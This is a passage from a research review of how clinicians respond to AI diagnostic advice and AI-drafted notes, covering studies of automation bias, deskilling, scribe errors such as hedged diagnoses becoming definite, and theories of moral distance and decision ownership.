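The same counts suggest that the physicians should not have kept their own answers more often. Excluding cases in which both were wrong, when the two disagreed and a citation looked supportive, CORA was right 121 times and the physician 23 times. Even when no citation looked supportive, CORA was right 50 times and the physician 25. Physicians who distrusted the unsupported answers kept 23 correct answers of their own and 33 wrong ones. By these counts, CORA was right in about 87.5% of the 736 decisions, so a physician who copied it every time would have beaten the assisted average of 82.6%. However, she would not have authored any of these decisions in the thick sense, because her own assessment would have made no difference.

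The figures on resistance are imprecise because they come from only 48 decisions. Chanda and colleagues also did not assign good and bad citations at random. The physicians rated the passages after seeing CORA's answer, and those who already found the answer convincing may have rated the passages more generously. In that case, the supportive rating would partly be a result of persuasion rather than its cause. No group reconsidered its answers without AI, so some of the improvement may have come from taking a second look.

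### Wrong advice and experience

Dratsch and colleagues (2023) ran the best-known experiment on wrong advice in radiology. They asked 27 radiologists to sort 50 mammograms into the standard categories that determine follow-up, and each mammogram came with a suggestion supposedly from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the system's credibility, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* quotes Dratsch as surprised that the errors misled even highly experienced radiologists, though less than those with less experience.

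*The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues, 2026) found a wider gap among 20 radiology residents in Türkiye. The residents read descriptions of 15 invented breast cases, each with an AI estimate of the risk of cancer, and chose how to manage each one. The table shows the share of correct categories in Dratsch's experiment and of correct management choices among the residents.

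| Readers | Correct with right advice | Correct with wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced radiologists | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced radiologists | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced radiologists | 82.3% | 45.5% |
| Residents in years 1 to 3 | 77.3% | 45.3% |
| Residents in years 4 and 5, after a breast imaging rotation | 90.7% | 89.3% |

The senior residents seem to have recognised the bad estimates, giving them a median confidence rating of 1 out of 5, while the junior residents gave them 3. When the AI underestimated the risk in cancer cases, the junior residents' management accuracy fell from 92% to 48%. The senior residents were misled much less than the veterans in Dratsch's study, but the tasks were different. The residents worked from written findings, so part of the radiologist's job was already done, and some of the invented risk estimates were off by up to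 80 percentage points.

Both experiments probably overstate the harm. They compared wrong advice with right advice rather than with no advice, so each drop combines the damage from bad suggestions with the loss of help from good ones. Nobody knows how the inexperienced radiologists would have rated the 12 difficult mammograms without advice. Sánchez adds that an error rate of 12 in 40 is far above that of systems in clinical use, and that no patient depended on the readings. He also cites an experiment in which wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy about equally whether they believed it came from AI or from a human expert. Some of what researchers call automation bias may therefore be the difficulty people ordinarily have in rejecting advice when they are unsure.

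The same problem of comparison affects *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a randomised trial of wrong advice from a language model. Its 44 participants were doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training in using AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to work through six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendation for each. Half of the doctors received unaltered recommendations, while the other half received a set in which the researchers had inserted serious errors into three of the six.

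Blinded assessors gave doctors who received unaltered advice an average of 84.9% for their reasoning, compared with 73.3% for those whose advice included planted errors. The adjusted difference was 14 percentage points. The first-choice diagnosis was correct in 90.5% and 76.1% of cases, respectively. The second group also received three sound recommendations, so the gap on the flawed cases was probably larger than these averages suggest. Looking at the advice was optional, but NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of the doctors did so. The trial shows that training does not make doctors immune to flawed advice, but it can't show whether training helps because it had no untrained group.

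A few studies suggest that wrong advice leaves clinicians worse off than no advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, an article on medical education, describes a simulated diagnostic study of 223 healthcare professionals whose accuracy fell significantly below their baseline when the AI was wrong. *Black Box Warning* cites a study from practice in which clinicians accepted a computer's mistaken reading of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, in a quarter of cases. A tenth of the cases led to unnecessary drugs for heart rhythm or clotting. Such heart-tracing software is much older than language models, so the problem did not begin with them.

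### When the software marks nothing

Omission errors are harder to study, because researchers have to find cases that a real system missed. *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) studied ten readers from the British NHS breast screening programme, who had a median of 14 years' experience. The readers assessed 60 mammograms while cameras tracked their eyes, then read the same cases again six weeks later with a commercial AI tool that marks suspicious regions. The researchers deliberately included 14 cancers that the tool missed and 14 normal cases in which it marked something.

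Of the 14 cancers that the AI missed, readers caught a median of 71% when they worked alone and 39% with the tool. But readers did better with the tool on the 14 normal cases that the AI had wrongly marked, correctly clearing 39%, up from 21% alone. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes one normal mammogram that six of the ten readers wrongly marked without AI. Only two did so with AI, although it had marked three suspicious regions.

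The eye-tracking data offer a partial explanation. On the missed cancers, readers' eyes settled on 0.44 points per second, down from 0.47. Hall (2026), in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, reports that Taib and colleagues attribute the undetected cancers to "reduced search effort". But the 6% drop in points viewed per second is small compared with the fall in detection. Some readers may have looked straight at a cancer and dismissed it because the software had not marked it.

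The order of the readings could account for some of the effect. Everyone read without AI first and with it second. If the readers had simply become more reluctant to call women back for tests in the second round, they would have missed more cancers and cleared more normal cases. The study was also small, and in ordinary screening the tool would miss far fewer cancers than it did in a set chosen for those failures.

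### Wrong labels that outlast the evidence

*Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested whether clinicians stop trusting a bad system once they see how its patients fare. In two online experiments, with 105 and 118 self-reported physicians, participants treated 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI had labelled half of the patients highly sensitive to a new drug and the other half less sensitive. For each patient, the participant decided whether to give the drug and immediately learned whether the patient had recovered.

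In the first experiment, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it, regardless of how they were labelled. Physicians gave the drug to 89% of the patients labelled "highly sensitive" and 56% of the others. Afterwards they rated its effectiveness at 69.5 out of 100 for the "highly sensitive" patients and 51 for the others, although the correct rating for both groups was 50.

The physicians' own choices helped hide the AI's mistake. At those treatment rates, about 19 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients would recover, compared with about 14 of the 30 others. A physician who noticed only the recoveries would think the AI had been right, even though the gap arose because she had treated the "highly sensitive" group more often. To discover the error, she would have had to compare treated patients across the two groups or treat both groups equally for a while.

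In the second experiment, 70% of patients recovered with or without the drug, so its true effectiveness was zero. Physicians still gave it to 78% of the patients the AI had labelled sensitive to it and 37% of the others, and rated its effectiveness at 67.6 and 47.2 for the two groups. People often credit a useless treatment when most patients get better anyway, so the AI did not cause all of the physicians' false belief in the drug, but its labels explain why that belief was stronger for the "sensitive" patients.

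Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that this may not have been bias. Physicians learn to follow tested classifications unless they have a strong reason not to, and the participants knew nothing else about the disease or the drug. They may have assumed that someone had validated the AI. That is a fair defence of how they treated the first few patients but a weaker one of their final ratings, which they gave after seeing 60 outcomes. In the first experiment, neither participants' attitude to AI in general nor their rating of this system's reliability predicted how far they followed the labels. Asking clinicians how much they trust a system may therefore be a poor way to measure how much it influences them.

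### Clinicians who give AI too little weight

Other research finds that doctors give AI advice too little weight. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2023, revised 2025), Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues had 227 professional radiologists assess chest X-rays with and without an AI's estimated probabilities of disease. The AI was more accurate than 78% of them, yet its estimates did not improve their diagnoses on average, while access to the patient's clinical history did.

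Agarwal and colleagues compared the radiologists with an ideal reasoner who gives each piece of information the weight it deserves. They define automation bias as giving the AI too much weight relative to one's own information, and automation neglect as giving it too little. The radiologists moved towards the AI's estimates, but not far enough. They also treated the AI's reading and their own as independent, although both were based partly on the same image.

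In a hypothetical case, a radiologist sees a shadow and puts the odds of pneumonia at 3 to 1. If the AI's result were independent evidence, it would double the odds to 6 to 1. But if the AI is responding to the same shadow, its result adds almost nothing, and the odds should stay close to 3 to 1. A radiologist who doubles them has counted the shadow twice. In the researchers' model, giving the AI too little weight only loses some of its benefit, whereas double counting can make a diagnosis worse than it would have been without help. In the experiment, AI support helped when the radiologists were unsure and hurt when they were confident.

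Radiologists can show automation neglect on average and automation bias in particular cases, because someone who ignores many good estimates can still give up a correct reading when the software contradicts it. The form of the advice may also matter, since Agarwal's radiologists saw probabilities and Dratsch's saw a single category. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that most cases should go either to a radiologist alone or to the AI alone, unless radiologists learn to combine the AI's estimates with their own judgement better. A radiologist working that way would be the sole author of some diagnoses and have no part in the others.

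Sánchez describes a similarly puzzling trial in which 50 physicians worked through complex written cases with or without access to the language model GPT-4. The median score was 76% with access and 74% without, which was not a significant difference, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The physicians with access may have asked it poor questions, or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impressions, but the trial did not test either explanation.

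*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (Tao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) provides the best contrary evidence from real clinics. In two Chinese hospitals, 2,069 patients or their carers either talked to a chatbot before seeing a specialist or saw the specialist directly. The chatbot took a history and sent the specialist a report with possible diagnoses and tests. If the 111 specialists had been copying these reports, their notes should have looked different from notes on patients who had no report. A program trained to tell the two sets of notes apart did little better than chance. The researchers also found no significant differences in the histories, examinations, diagnoses, tests or treatments that the specialists recorded.

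This is reassuring about wholesale copying, but it could easily miss automation bias. The reports agreed with the specialists' diagnoses in 66.7% of cases and rarely contradicted them, since most of the remaining notes had nothing to compare. If a report usually contains what the specialist would have concluded, her notes will look the same whether she thought the case through or accepted the report. The researchers planted no errors, so there were few chances to see anyone follow bad advice. Specialists spent about 15 seconds reading each report and then saw patients for 3.1 minutes on average instead of 4.4. The reports did enter their thinking, even if the notes don't show it. Of the 72 specialists who found the system useful for their decisions, 63 valued its suggested diagnoses.

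### Lost skill and the ability to overrule

The experiments so far lasted minutes or weeks. Over months or years, a clinician who leaves part of a task to software may get worse at doing it herself, which researchers call deskilling. Sánchez searched four databases in July and August 2026 and found direct evidence of deskilling in only one study, by Budzyń and colleagues.

During a colonoscopy, a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI tools help by highlighting possible growths on the screen. In one trial of 685 patients, AI raised the share in whom doctors found at least one adenoma from 40.4% to 54.8%. Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres, 795 in the three months before the centres introduced an AI tool and 648 in the three months after. The share of these colonoscopies in which the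 19 doctors, all experienced, found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%.

A fall of six percentage points is large for a procedure meant to prevent cancer, and it remained after the researchers adjusted for other differences. But as Sánchez points out, this was a before-and-after comparison, not a randomised trial. Seasonal changes or other trends could have contributed to the fall, as could differences between patients who had a colonoscopy without AI after the tool arrived and those who had one before it. The study also can't show whether the loss lasts, or whether it was a loss of skill at all. Doctors used to a prompt might have been less watchful without one, and could perhaps recover within days.

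Either kind of loss would make it harder to overrule the software. The clinician has to notice that something is wrong, be confident enough to act, and be able to give a reason. A doctor who no longer spots a flat adenoma for herself can't notice that the AI has missed it. She still has the right to disagree but no longer knows when she should. If a hospital also expects her to justify every override, or if she fears being sued for one, she will seldom act on a vague doubt.

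The research on experience fits this account. In Rosbach's study, pathologists relied less on the AI if they had more experience or had felt more confident in their unaided estimates. Among Dusunceli Atman's residents, those who withstood bad advice were the ones who had finished their breast imaging rotation. They had presumably learned to judge cases for themselves. Residents who train with the software always on might never learn to do this, although none of these studies followed trainees to find out. For this reason, an editorial published with the mammography eye-tracking study and quoted by AuntMinnie calls for particular care in preparing residents.

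The dilemma gets harder as software improves and errors become rarer, because reliance is more often justified but clinicians get less practice at catching the errors that remain. Paola Clauser, a radiologist at the Medical University of Vienna, warns in the same editorial, as Hall reports, that even experienced radiologists who are used to a good system might overlook a decline after a software update. The physicians in the experiments by Vinas and colleagues saw the outcome of every case within seconds and still didn't detect a useless classification, whereas in screening a missed cancer may not be discovered for years.

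### Biased decisions that feel like one's own

A clinician who accepts a wrong suggestion may not feel that she has handed over the decision, so automation bias may not be a good measure of lost authorship. A physician in Chanda's study who gave up a correct answer had first worked out that answer herself, then read the sources and judged that they supported the other one. She could give her own reasons for the change, even though they were bad ones, and she probably felt that she had made up her own mind.

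Omission errors are even less likely to feel like deference. A radiologist who misses a cancer the software did not mark has no memory of following advice. She looked at the image, saw nothing worrying and reported it as normal, as she would have done without the software. If the missing mark made her search less carefully, she has no obvious way of knowing. Confidence is no safeguard either, since the pathologists in Rosbach's study who felt more confident while working with the AI also relied on it more.

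Conversely, a doctor who approves correct recommendations all day without thinking about them makes no errors that a study of automation bias could count, yet she may feel like the operator of a machine. Another doctor may reject good advice, get the diagnosis wrong and feel entirely responsible for it. Felt authorship therefore can't be reliably inferred from accuracy or from the AI's influence, and these experiments measured mainly accuracy. To find out how often automation bias accompanies a loss of authorship, researchers would have to plant wrong advice and then ask the clinicians who followed it whose decision it was.

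## Signing notes and messages that AI has drafted

When a doctor signs a note that software has drafted, she puts her name to sentences she didn't write. Authorship here literally means who wrote the text, so researchers can study part of it by comparing the draft with the signed version, without asking clinicians how they feel.

### From conversation to signed record

Doctors put their names to other people's sentences long before AI. Emergency departments have employed human scribes to write notes, and *Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine* cites a programme in two departments that cut documentation time by 36%. With dictation software, on the other hand, the doctor composes the sentences and the program only transcribes them. An ambient scribe composes the note too, as *From Clinical Encounter to Draft Documentation* explains. The process has four steps:

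1. A phone or computer records the consultation.
2. Speech-recognition software turns the recording into text and tries to work out who said what.
3. A language model selects what seems relevant and writes it up under headings such as history, examination, and assessment and plan.
4. The clinician reads the draft, changes what she wants to change, and signs.

Inbox tools start from a patient's written message instead of a recording. The clinician can send the drafted reply, edit it or write her own.

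A clinician who signs an AI-drafted note attests that she saw the patient, found what the note describes and reached the assessment it contains. She is then responsible for the note, whether or not the reasoning in it is her own. In *AI in clinical documentation* (2026), the physician Harvey Castro points out that notes are also used for billing and as evidence in malpractice claims, and argues that clicking "sign" is not the same as authorship.

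The clinician who signs a note also answers for a tool she doesn't control. *Unseen Risks of Clinical Speech-to-Text Systems* (2026) observes that clinicians are legally responsible for a note's accuracy, while vendors decide how the system works and when to update it. Afshar and Baumann (2026), investigators on a Wisconsin trial, warned in *A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence* that an AI scribe might behave differently in week 15 than in week 2, and that the hospital got no notice of sudden changes.

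### What composing a note does

A doctor may leave a consultation with dozens of facts in mind. To write the assessment herself, she selects the facts that matter, puts the problems in order and states how sure she is about each. While doing this, she may notice that something doesn't fit. When she reviews an AI draft, the AI has already done the selecting and ordering, and her main task is to check whether each sentence is true. She could find every sentence true even if the note left out a fact that would have changed her mind.

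In *Clinicians’ rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes*, Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026) draw on interviews with 30 clinicians at the University of California, Irvine, to conclude that an accurate record of a conversation is not yet a good clinical note. Someone still has to judge what is relevant, where it belongs, who the source was and how strongly the evidence supports it. Specialists in particular said that drafts lacked their reasoning about competing diagnoses. A psychiatry clinician called the drafted assessments "severely lacking" because the work involves inferring what patients mean from what they say.

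The evidence that reviewing weakens reasoning is indirect. Biro and Salvador's brief for AHRQ raises the concern, but does not report as a finding, that clinicians who use scribes may remember less about their patients. It cites the generation effect, in which people remember information better if they produced it than if they only read it. The idea that reviewers struggle to notice missing material has better support. *For the record*, a review of scribe technology, notes that omissions may be especially hard to catch because the clinician has to recognise what isn't there. But neither point shows that doctors who write their notes make better decisions than doctors who review drafts, which would take a direct comparison.

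Doctors may not lose much authorship when AI drafts their notes. They often make up their minds in the consulting room and write afterwards, and even before AI they did not compose many of their notes from scratch. Of the 66 practitioners in the Wisconsin trial, 56 had used templates before they got an AI scribe, and 12 had used human scribes. Some of Guo's interviewees had also started to compose aloud. They described examination findings as they went, or ended the visit by going through the plan for each problem so that the scribe would record it. A doctor who does this still chooses what to include, puts it in order and commits to it, and the patient is there to correct her. She risks losing more authorship when she says little about her reasoning and leaves the model to infer it.

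### How much clinicians change

At the University of California, Davis, 31 physicians volunteered to use an AI scribe for two months in 2024 and produced 7,545 notes. Taylor, Jost and colleagues (2026), in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, had editing data for 960 of them. The physicians changed a median of 9% of the words and signed 14.9% of the notes exactly as drafted. Individual physicians changed between 1.9% and 69.3% of the words on average. *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting* reported similar results in a single medical group, where 21.1% of 494 notes needed no editing and 83.6% needed changes to less than a quarter of the text.

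These percentages are a poor measure of authorship. In a 400-word note, a 9% change is 36 words, which could all be corrections to names and grammar. Adding the word "possible" before a diagnosis changes only 0.25% of the note, but it makes the diagnosis less certain. A doctor who leaves a note unedited may have read it closely and agreed with it, or barely looked at it. In *Exploring the Potential of Ambient AI for Inpatient Documentation*, junior doctors who tried AI-drafted ward-round notes in a simulation expected to review everything themselves before using it. Edit counts can't show whether doctors do this when they are busy.

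The content of the edits is more informative. For *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* (2026), Guo and colleagues compared drafts with final versions in 200 notes by 73 clinicians, and sorted 713 edited passages by what had changed. Since one passage could involve several kinds of change, the shares overlap:

| What the clinician changed | Share of edited passages |
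|---|---|
| Tests, procedures and orders | 40.0% |
| Symptoms | 30.3% |
| Medication | 27.3% |
| Diagnoses | 25.9% |
| Medical history | 18.9% |
| Lay or technical wording | 7.2% |
| Degree of certainty | 4.1% |

So when these clinicians edited notes, they mostly changed the medical content rather than the wording. That counts against the idea that they were signing mechanically, although the sample included only edited notes. But not every edit makes a note a better account of the doctor's own thinking. Guo's interviewees also added details to justify a bill or meet an insurer's criteria for an operation.

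### Errors before and after the signature

The Davis physicians also rated 356 of their drafts for safety. Of these, 18% left out something the physicians would have included, and 11.5% contained made-up information. In 19 notes (5.3%), at least one error could have caused serious harm if it had stayed in. One draft wrongly stated that the patient had diabetes, and another included an instruction to start aspirin for ankle pain, which was not the plan. The physicians were judging drafts of their own visits, so these figures exclude any errors they overlooked.

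Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *One note in three*, avoided that problem by checking notes against transcripts. They ran 142 recorded or scripted consultations through three commercial scribes, had AI models look for errors in the notes, and had other AI reviewers try to refute each error. At least one error survived in 31.3% of the 565 notes. That share depends heavily on how strict the reviewers are, and ranged from 28% to 97% under different standards in a sample of the notes, so the individual failures are more informative than the overall rate. Two of the three products wrote up physical examinations for telephone consultations. In one of these calls, the clinician had said aloud that an examination was impossible, but the draft still described the patient's rash under the examination heading, so a doctor who signed it would be attesting to an examination that never took place.

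Both studies counted errors in drafts, and careful review can remove many of them. *For the record* cites research on speech-recognition notes in which human review reduced clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%. Review is probably less effective for ambient drafts. A doctor checking her own dictation knows what she meant to say and is looking for words the software transcribed incorrectly, but she can compare an ambient draft only with her memory of the visit. Checking also takes time. In simulations described in the same paper, clinicians needed an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each draft.

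### How "possibly asthma" becomes asthma

To continue the invented sepsis case, suppose the woman has recovered and gone home. She still has heart failure, and she sees her family doctor because she wakes at night breathless and wheezing. Either asthma or fluid from her failing heart could explain this.

| Stage | What happens |
|---|---|
| Consultation | The doctor says, "It's possibly asthma, but it could be fluid from your heart, so let's do some breathing tests." |
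| Draft | "Asthma causing nocturnal breathlessness and wheeze. Breathing tests ordered." |
| Review | The doctor corrects the dose of a heart drug further down and signs. |
| Next visit | A colleague copies "asthma" into the list of past conditions. |
| Heart clinic | A cardiologist considers a beta-blocker, which helps many people with heart failure but can narrow the airways in asthma. She decides against it. |
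| Next admission | An AI summary of the record begins, "Woman with heart failure and asthma." |

The breathing tests show no sign of asthma, but the result goes to a different part of the record and nobody removes the diagnosis.

Guo's interviews support the first step. One clinician said "I say 'possibly this'… and the AI writes it as if it's definitive". Another found that the draft presented a diagnosis as confirmed unless they said explicitly that the tests were meant to confirm it. More than half of the 30 clinicians said they adjusted the certainty of drafts. In the comparison of edited notes, clinicians changed "due to" to "likely due to", and replaced a stated muscle disease with a suspected drug reaction after a negative test. Such edits made up only 4.1% of the total, but some of the changes to diagnoses also made the notes less certain. Without recordings of the visits, the researchers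 couldn't tell how many overconfident sentences the clinicians had missed.

The hypothetical doctor could easily overlook the missing "possibly" because the sentence is fluent, the symptoms are right, and she did order the tests. She is more likely to look for false statements than for a missing qualifier.

The later steps are also plausible. *Unseen Risks of Clinical Speech-to-Text Systems* warns that errors can spread when clinicians copy old notes into new ones. Liu, Nguyen and Gurgenci (2026), in *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop*, tested whether errors also spread when language models summarise notes. Using records from 300 hospital admissions, they had one model add an unsupported diagnosis to a note as an open possibility, then had other models summarise the stay. The main model repeated the added diagnosis in 24.6% of summaries when it was a condition that often accompanies the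 patient's main illness, and in 16.1% when it was not. Standard measures of summary quality did not detect the problem.

The models almost always kept the added diagnosis as a possibility and presented it as confirmed in at most 0.6% of cases. This suggests that the greatest danger to the woman with heart failure may arise in the first draft. If the doctor had restored "possibly" there, later summaries might have preserved it, and the cardiologist might have asked about the tests. Liu and colleagues did not test a diagnosis that was already firm, but there is no obvious reason for models to repeat one less often. Even a hedged diagnosis could cause harm. A clinician on the team reviewed 24 of the additions, judged 14 to be truly unsupported and found that 7 of those had reached the summary. Five of the seven seemed likely to prompt unnecessary tests or change the patient's care.

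The family doctor decided at that visit to leave the question open until the tests came back. But the note she signed recorded a diagnosis of asthma under her name. If the cardiologist rang to ask why, she would have no reasons to give, because she had not made that diagnosis.

### Drafted replies to patients

Clinicians seem more willing to discard AI-drafted messages than AI-drafted notes. At a large health system in New York City, 75 professionals used AI drafts only 19.4% of the time between October 2023 and August 2024, according to *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025). Better prompts raised use from 12% to 20%. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* also found that clinicians in live pilots rarely used AI drafts and nearly always edited those they did use.

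Clinicians had good reasons to be choosy about which drafts they used. Mass General Brigham's *Pitfalls and Opportunities for Generative AI in Patient Messaging Systems* describes an earlier study in which 7% of drafted replies were unsafe to send unedited. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) describes a more recent study, in which researchers analysed 146,000 portal conversations between 10,105 patients and their primary care physicians. They built a tool that compares AI replies with real ones, and used it to test models including Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT. Patient Care Online's *AI Drafts for Patient Portal Replies* (2026) reports that the drafts often missed the clinical context and that correcting them could add work.

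Even if doctors use few of the drafts, the drafts may still influence what they write. A doctor might close a draft that recommends waiting a week, then write her own message recommending the same thing. Another might rewrite every sentence but still answer only the questions that the draft answered. As with wrong diagnostic advice, measuring this influence would require comparing these messages with what doctors write unaided. An AI's figure swayed the pathologists in Rosbach's study even after they had made their own estimates, so some influence would be unsurprising here, where a doctor may see the draft before she has formed a view.

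### Whether the text still sounds like its signatory

Many clinicians notice when a draft doesn't sound like them. One of Guo's interviewees complained that the notes "sounded like an internal medicine doctor… I'm a subspecialist". Another wanted the scribe to record what the clinician said, not "its own version". Physicians interviewed for *Physician Perspectives on Ambient AI Scribes* welcomed the lighter workload but were largely negative about the notes' accuracy and style, especially their length. *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting*, however, found the tone appropriate in 90.3% of notes. These findings don't necessarily conflict, because a note can have a suitable professional tone without sounding like any particular doctor.

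Readers may not be able to tell whether a clinician or an AI wrote a message. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI* describes a test in which 49 healthcare professionals judged 20 replies to patients, half written by doctors and half by GPT-3.5, now a very old model. They recognised 73% of the AI's replies but only 50% of the doctors'. A colleague who reads a signed note therefore can't rely on its style to judge how much of the thinking was done by the person who signed it.

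AI drafts lack some information because it was never in the recording. A clinician quoted by TechTarget mentioned body language and hesitation, which doctors notice but rarely say aloud. HealthDay's *ACP Lower Quality Scores Seen for AI Versus Human Generated Visit Notes* (2026) summarises a study in which 30 raters compared notes from 11 AI scribes and 18 human note-takers on five standardised cases. The AI notes scored lower, and the missing information may be part of the reason.

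### The case for scribes

Clinicians type many of their notes late in the day. If software takes over this clerical work, they may have more attention left for clinical decisions. Two randomised trials tested whether AI scribes reduce the burden. *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025) compared two products, DAX Copilot and Nabla, with usual care. In the other trial, run in Wisconsin, practitioners started using a single product at randomly assigned times.

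| | *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* | Afshar and Baumann |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 238 outpatient physicians | 66 outpatient practitioners |
| Length | 2 months | 24 weeks |
| Time spent on notes | 9.5% less with Nabla than with usual care, no significant change with DAX | About 20 minutes less per 8-hour day |
| Burnout | Signs of improvement with both products | 20% lower |
| Accuracy | Users "occasionally" noticed clinically significant errors | 4.44 out of 5 in automated grading |

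The first trial may understate the benefit to regular users, because physicians used the scribes in only about a third of visits. All the participants in the second were willing to use the tool, so its results may overstate the benefit. In both trials, people knew whether they had a scribe when they rated their own exhaustion. Some of the time savings are also uncertain. Rethinking Clinical Trials' *Grand Rounds January 30, 2026* (2026) reports 30 minutes less work outside working hours with the Wisconsin scribe, but Afshar and Baumann's slides show that the saving fell to about 11 minutes and was no longer statistically significant once they removed the most extreme 3% of observations. A meta-analysis, *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI*, rates the evidence on documentation time as low in certainty and does not rule out an increase in that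 time.

The effect on burnout looks larger than the minutes saved would explain. In Wisconsin, the share of practitioners with high work exhaustion fell from 56.1% to 35.4%. Rebecca Mishuris, who co-wrote a non-randomised study with more than 1,800 scribe users, made the same point in Mass General Brigham's *AI Scribes Linked to Modest Reductions in EHR Documentation Time*, and called for research into how scribes change the way clinicians approach care. Clinicians may be relieved not to have to remember every detail until they have time to write it down. In a Pennsylvania pilot, *Clinician Experiences With Ambient Scribe Technology*, clinicians reported less mental burden and said that drafts helped them recall the visit, though proofreading sometimes cancelled out the gain. If a doctor would otherwise write her notes from memory in the evening, a draft made within minutes of the visit could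 help her record her reasoning more faithfully.

Neither trial measured whether doctors used the freed attention to think harder about diagnosis or treatment. Some of it may go to additional patients, since a large multisite study cited in *From Clinical Encounter to Draft Documentation* found that clinicians with scribes saw slightly more of them.

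## Distance from patients and consequences, and what clinicians say about it

A doctor whose AI scribe saves her 20 minutes a day can spend that time with her patients or see more of them, and either would keep her in contact with them. But several theories predict that people will care less about those their decisions affect when software stands between them. These theories draw mainly on war, business and bureaucracy, and they fit clinicians' accounts only in part.

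### Buffers, excuses and distance

Cummings (2006), in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design*, described how an interface can become a moral buffer, a psychological distance that lets people separate themselves ethically from their actions. The article concentrates on military systems. Cummings argued that users feel even less responsible when they see the interface as a legitimate authority.

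A hospital alert can have that kind of authority. In the invented sepsis case, the hospital had chosen the software, and its alert was worded like a protocol and gave the night doctor a complete set of orders. But a buffer spares a doctor less discomfort than it spares a soldier firing a missile, because the doctor means to help rather than harm. The exceptions are when she knowingly takes a risk or refuses a treatment.

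*Moral distance, AI, and the ethics of care* (Villegas-Galaviz and Martin, 2023) contrasts moral distance with the psychologist Albert Bandura's idea of moral disengagement, which it summarises as people convincing themselves that they are doing no harm, or that ethical principles do not apply to them. Moral distance is an actual gap that keeps a person from taking in the whole moral situation. Physical, temporal and cultural distance are matters of proximity, while the other three kinds in the table come from bureaucracy. This report adds the clinical examples.

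| Source of distance | What it means | Possible clinical example |
|---|---|---|
| Physical | The decision-maker does not meet the person affected | A doctor signs a sepsis order set from her desk |
| Temporal | The consequences come much later | Software misses a cancer that nobody finds for years |
| Cultural | One group's standards decide what happens to another | A hospital uses a model built for a different population |
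| Hierarchy | People defer to an authority, which may be the AI | A junior doctor does not question an alert her hospital approved |
| Complex processes | Many people contribute, so each feels less responsible | A developer, a committee, a doctor and a nurse all shape one order |
| Principlism | People apply rules blindly, whatever the circumstances | Every patient who meets the criteria gets the same fluid |

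The theories make different predictions about the night doctor. If physical distance is the problem, walking to the bedside should restore her concern for the patient, whatever recommendation is on the screen. If bureaucracy is the problem, she could stand at the bedside and still feel that the order belongs to the hospital. The effect of a moral buffer should depend on how authoritative the alert seems. A morally disengaged doctor might see clearly that the fluid is dangerous and tell herself that the protocol left her no choice.

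Villegas-Galaviz and Martin argue from examples and earlier theory, not from new data. Their strongest example is Amazon, whose software rated delivery drivers and dismissed them by email, with no manager involved. A clinician who reviews a recommendation is still involved, so the theory should apply less strongly to her. Villegas-Galaviz and Martin also accept that distance can help, because a decision-maker who never meets the people affected has less opportunity for favouritism. For instance, being rude to the nurses does not change a patient's risk score.

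Experiments outside medicine partly support the idea of a buffer. In one, 274 people oversaw a simulated autonomous drone in ten critical situations. Each situation could be resolved in six ways, but an AI system limited some participants to four, two or one. Those with a single option felt less morally responsible if the drone crashed, but they did not hold the AI or its developer more responsible. Similarly, in the coercion experiments by Caspar and colleagues, people felt much less responsible when they had to obey an instruction, but not when they could ignore it.

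In the drone simulation, no real person could be harmed, and participants given only one option could not get around the restriction. A doctor has a duty to a particular patient and can nearly always untick a box, even if it takes effort. These experiments give reason to expect people to feel less responsible when a system leaves them no real alternative, but they can't show whether a doctor who has alternatives would care less about her patient.

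### Whose values a decision carries

A clinician might be distant from her decision without feeling that she is. Zeiser (2024), in *Owning Decisions*, separates three questions about responsibility: who is to blame for a decision, who can explain and justify it, and whose decision it was. The same person is often the answer to all three, but a manager may take the blame for her employee's choice. Zeiser calls the third attributability, and considers a decision attributable to someone if it reflects her own value judgements.

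Zeiser's example is Susan, a recruiter who tries to hire a diverse staff but sometimes puts team spirit or specialist skills first. She uses AI to rank applicants to save time. She broadly understands the tool, but she can't see exactly how it weighs experience against education or how it handles her commitment to gender balance. If she follows the ranking without understanding the reasons for it, she hires someone based partly on priorities she never adopted.

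This is an attributability gap, which arises when a tool presupposes values that significantly influence the outcome and the person using it has not endorsed those values as her own. For Zeiser, even if Susan happens to share those values exactly, the decision expresses Susan's judgement only if she knew the software relied on them. The gap can exist whether she is unsure whose priorities she was following or entirely confident that they were hers.

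The order set in the invented case also has values built into it. The fluid is ticked for every patient, which puts the danger of delay above the danger of overloading a weak heart. The doctor who examines the patient and removes the fluid has made that trade-off herself for this patient, while the doctor who signs from her desk has not considered it.

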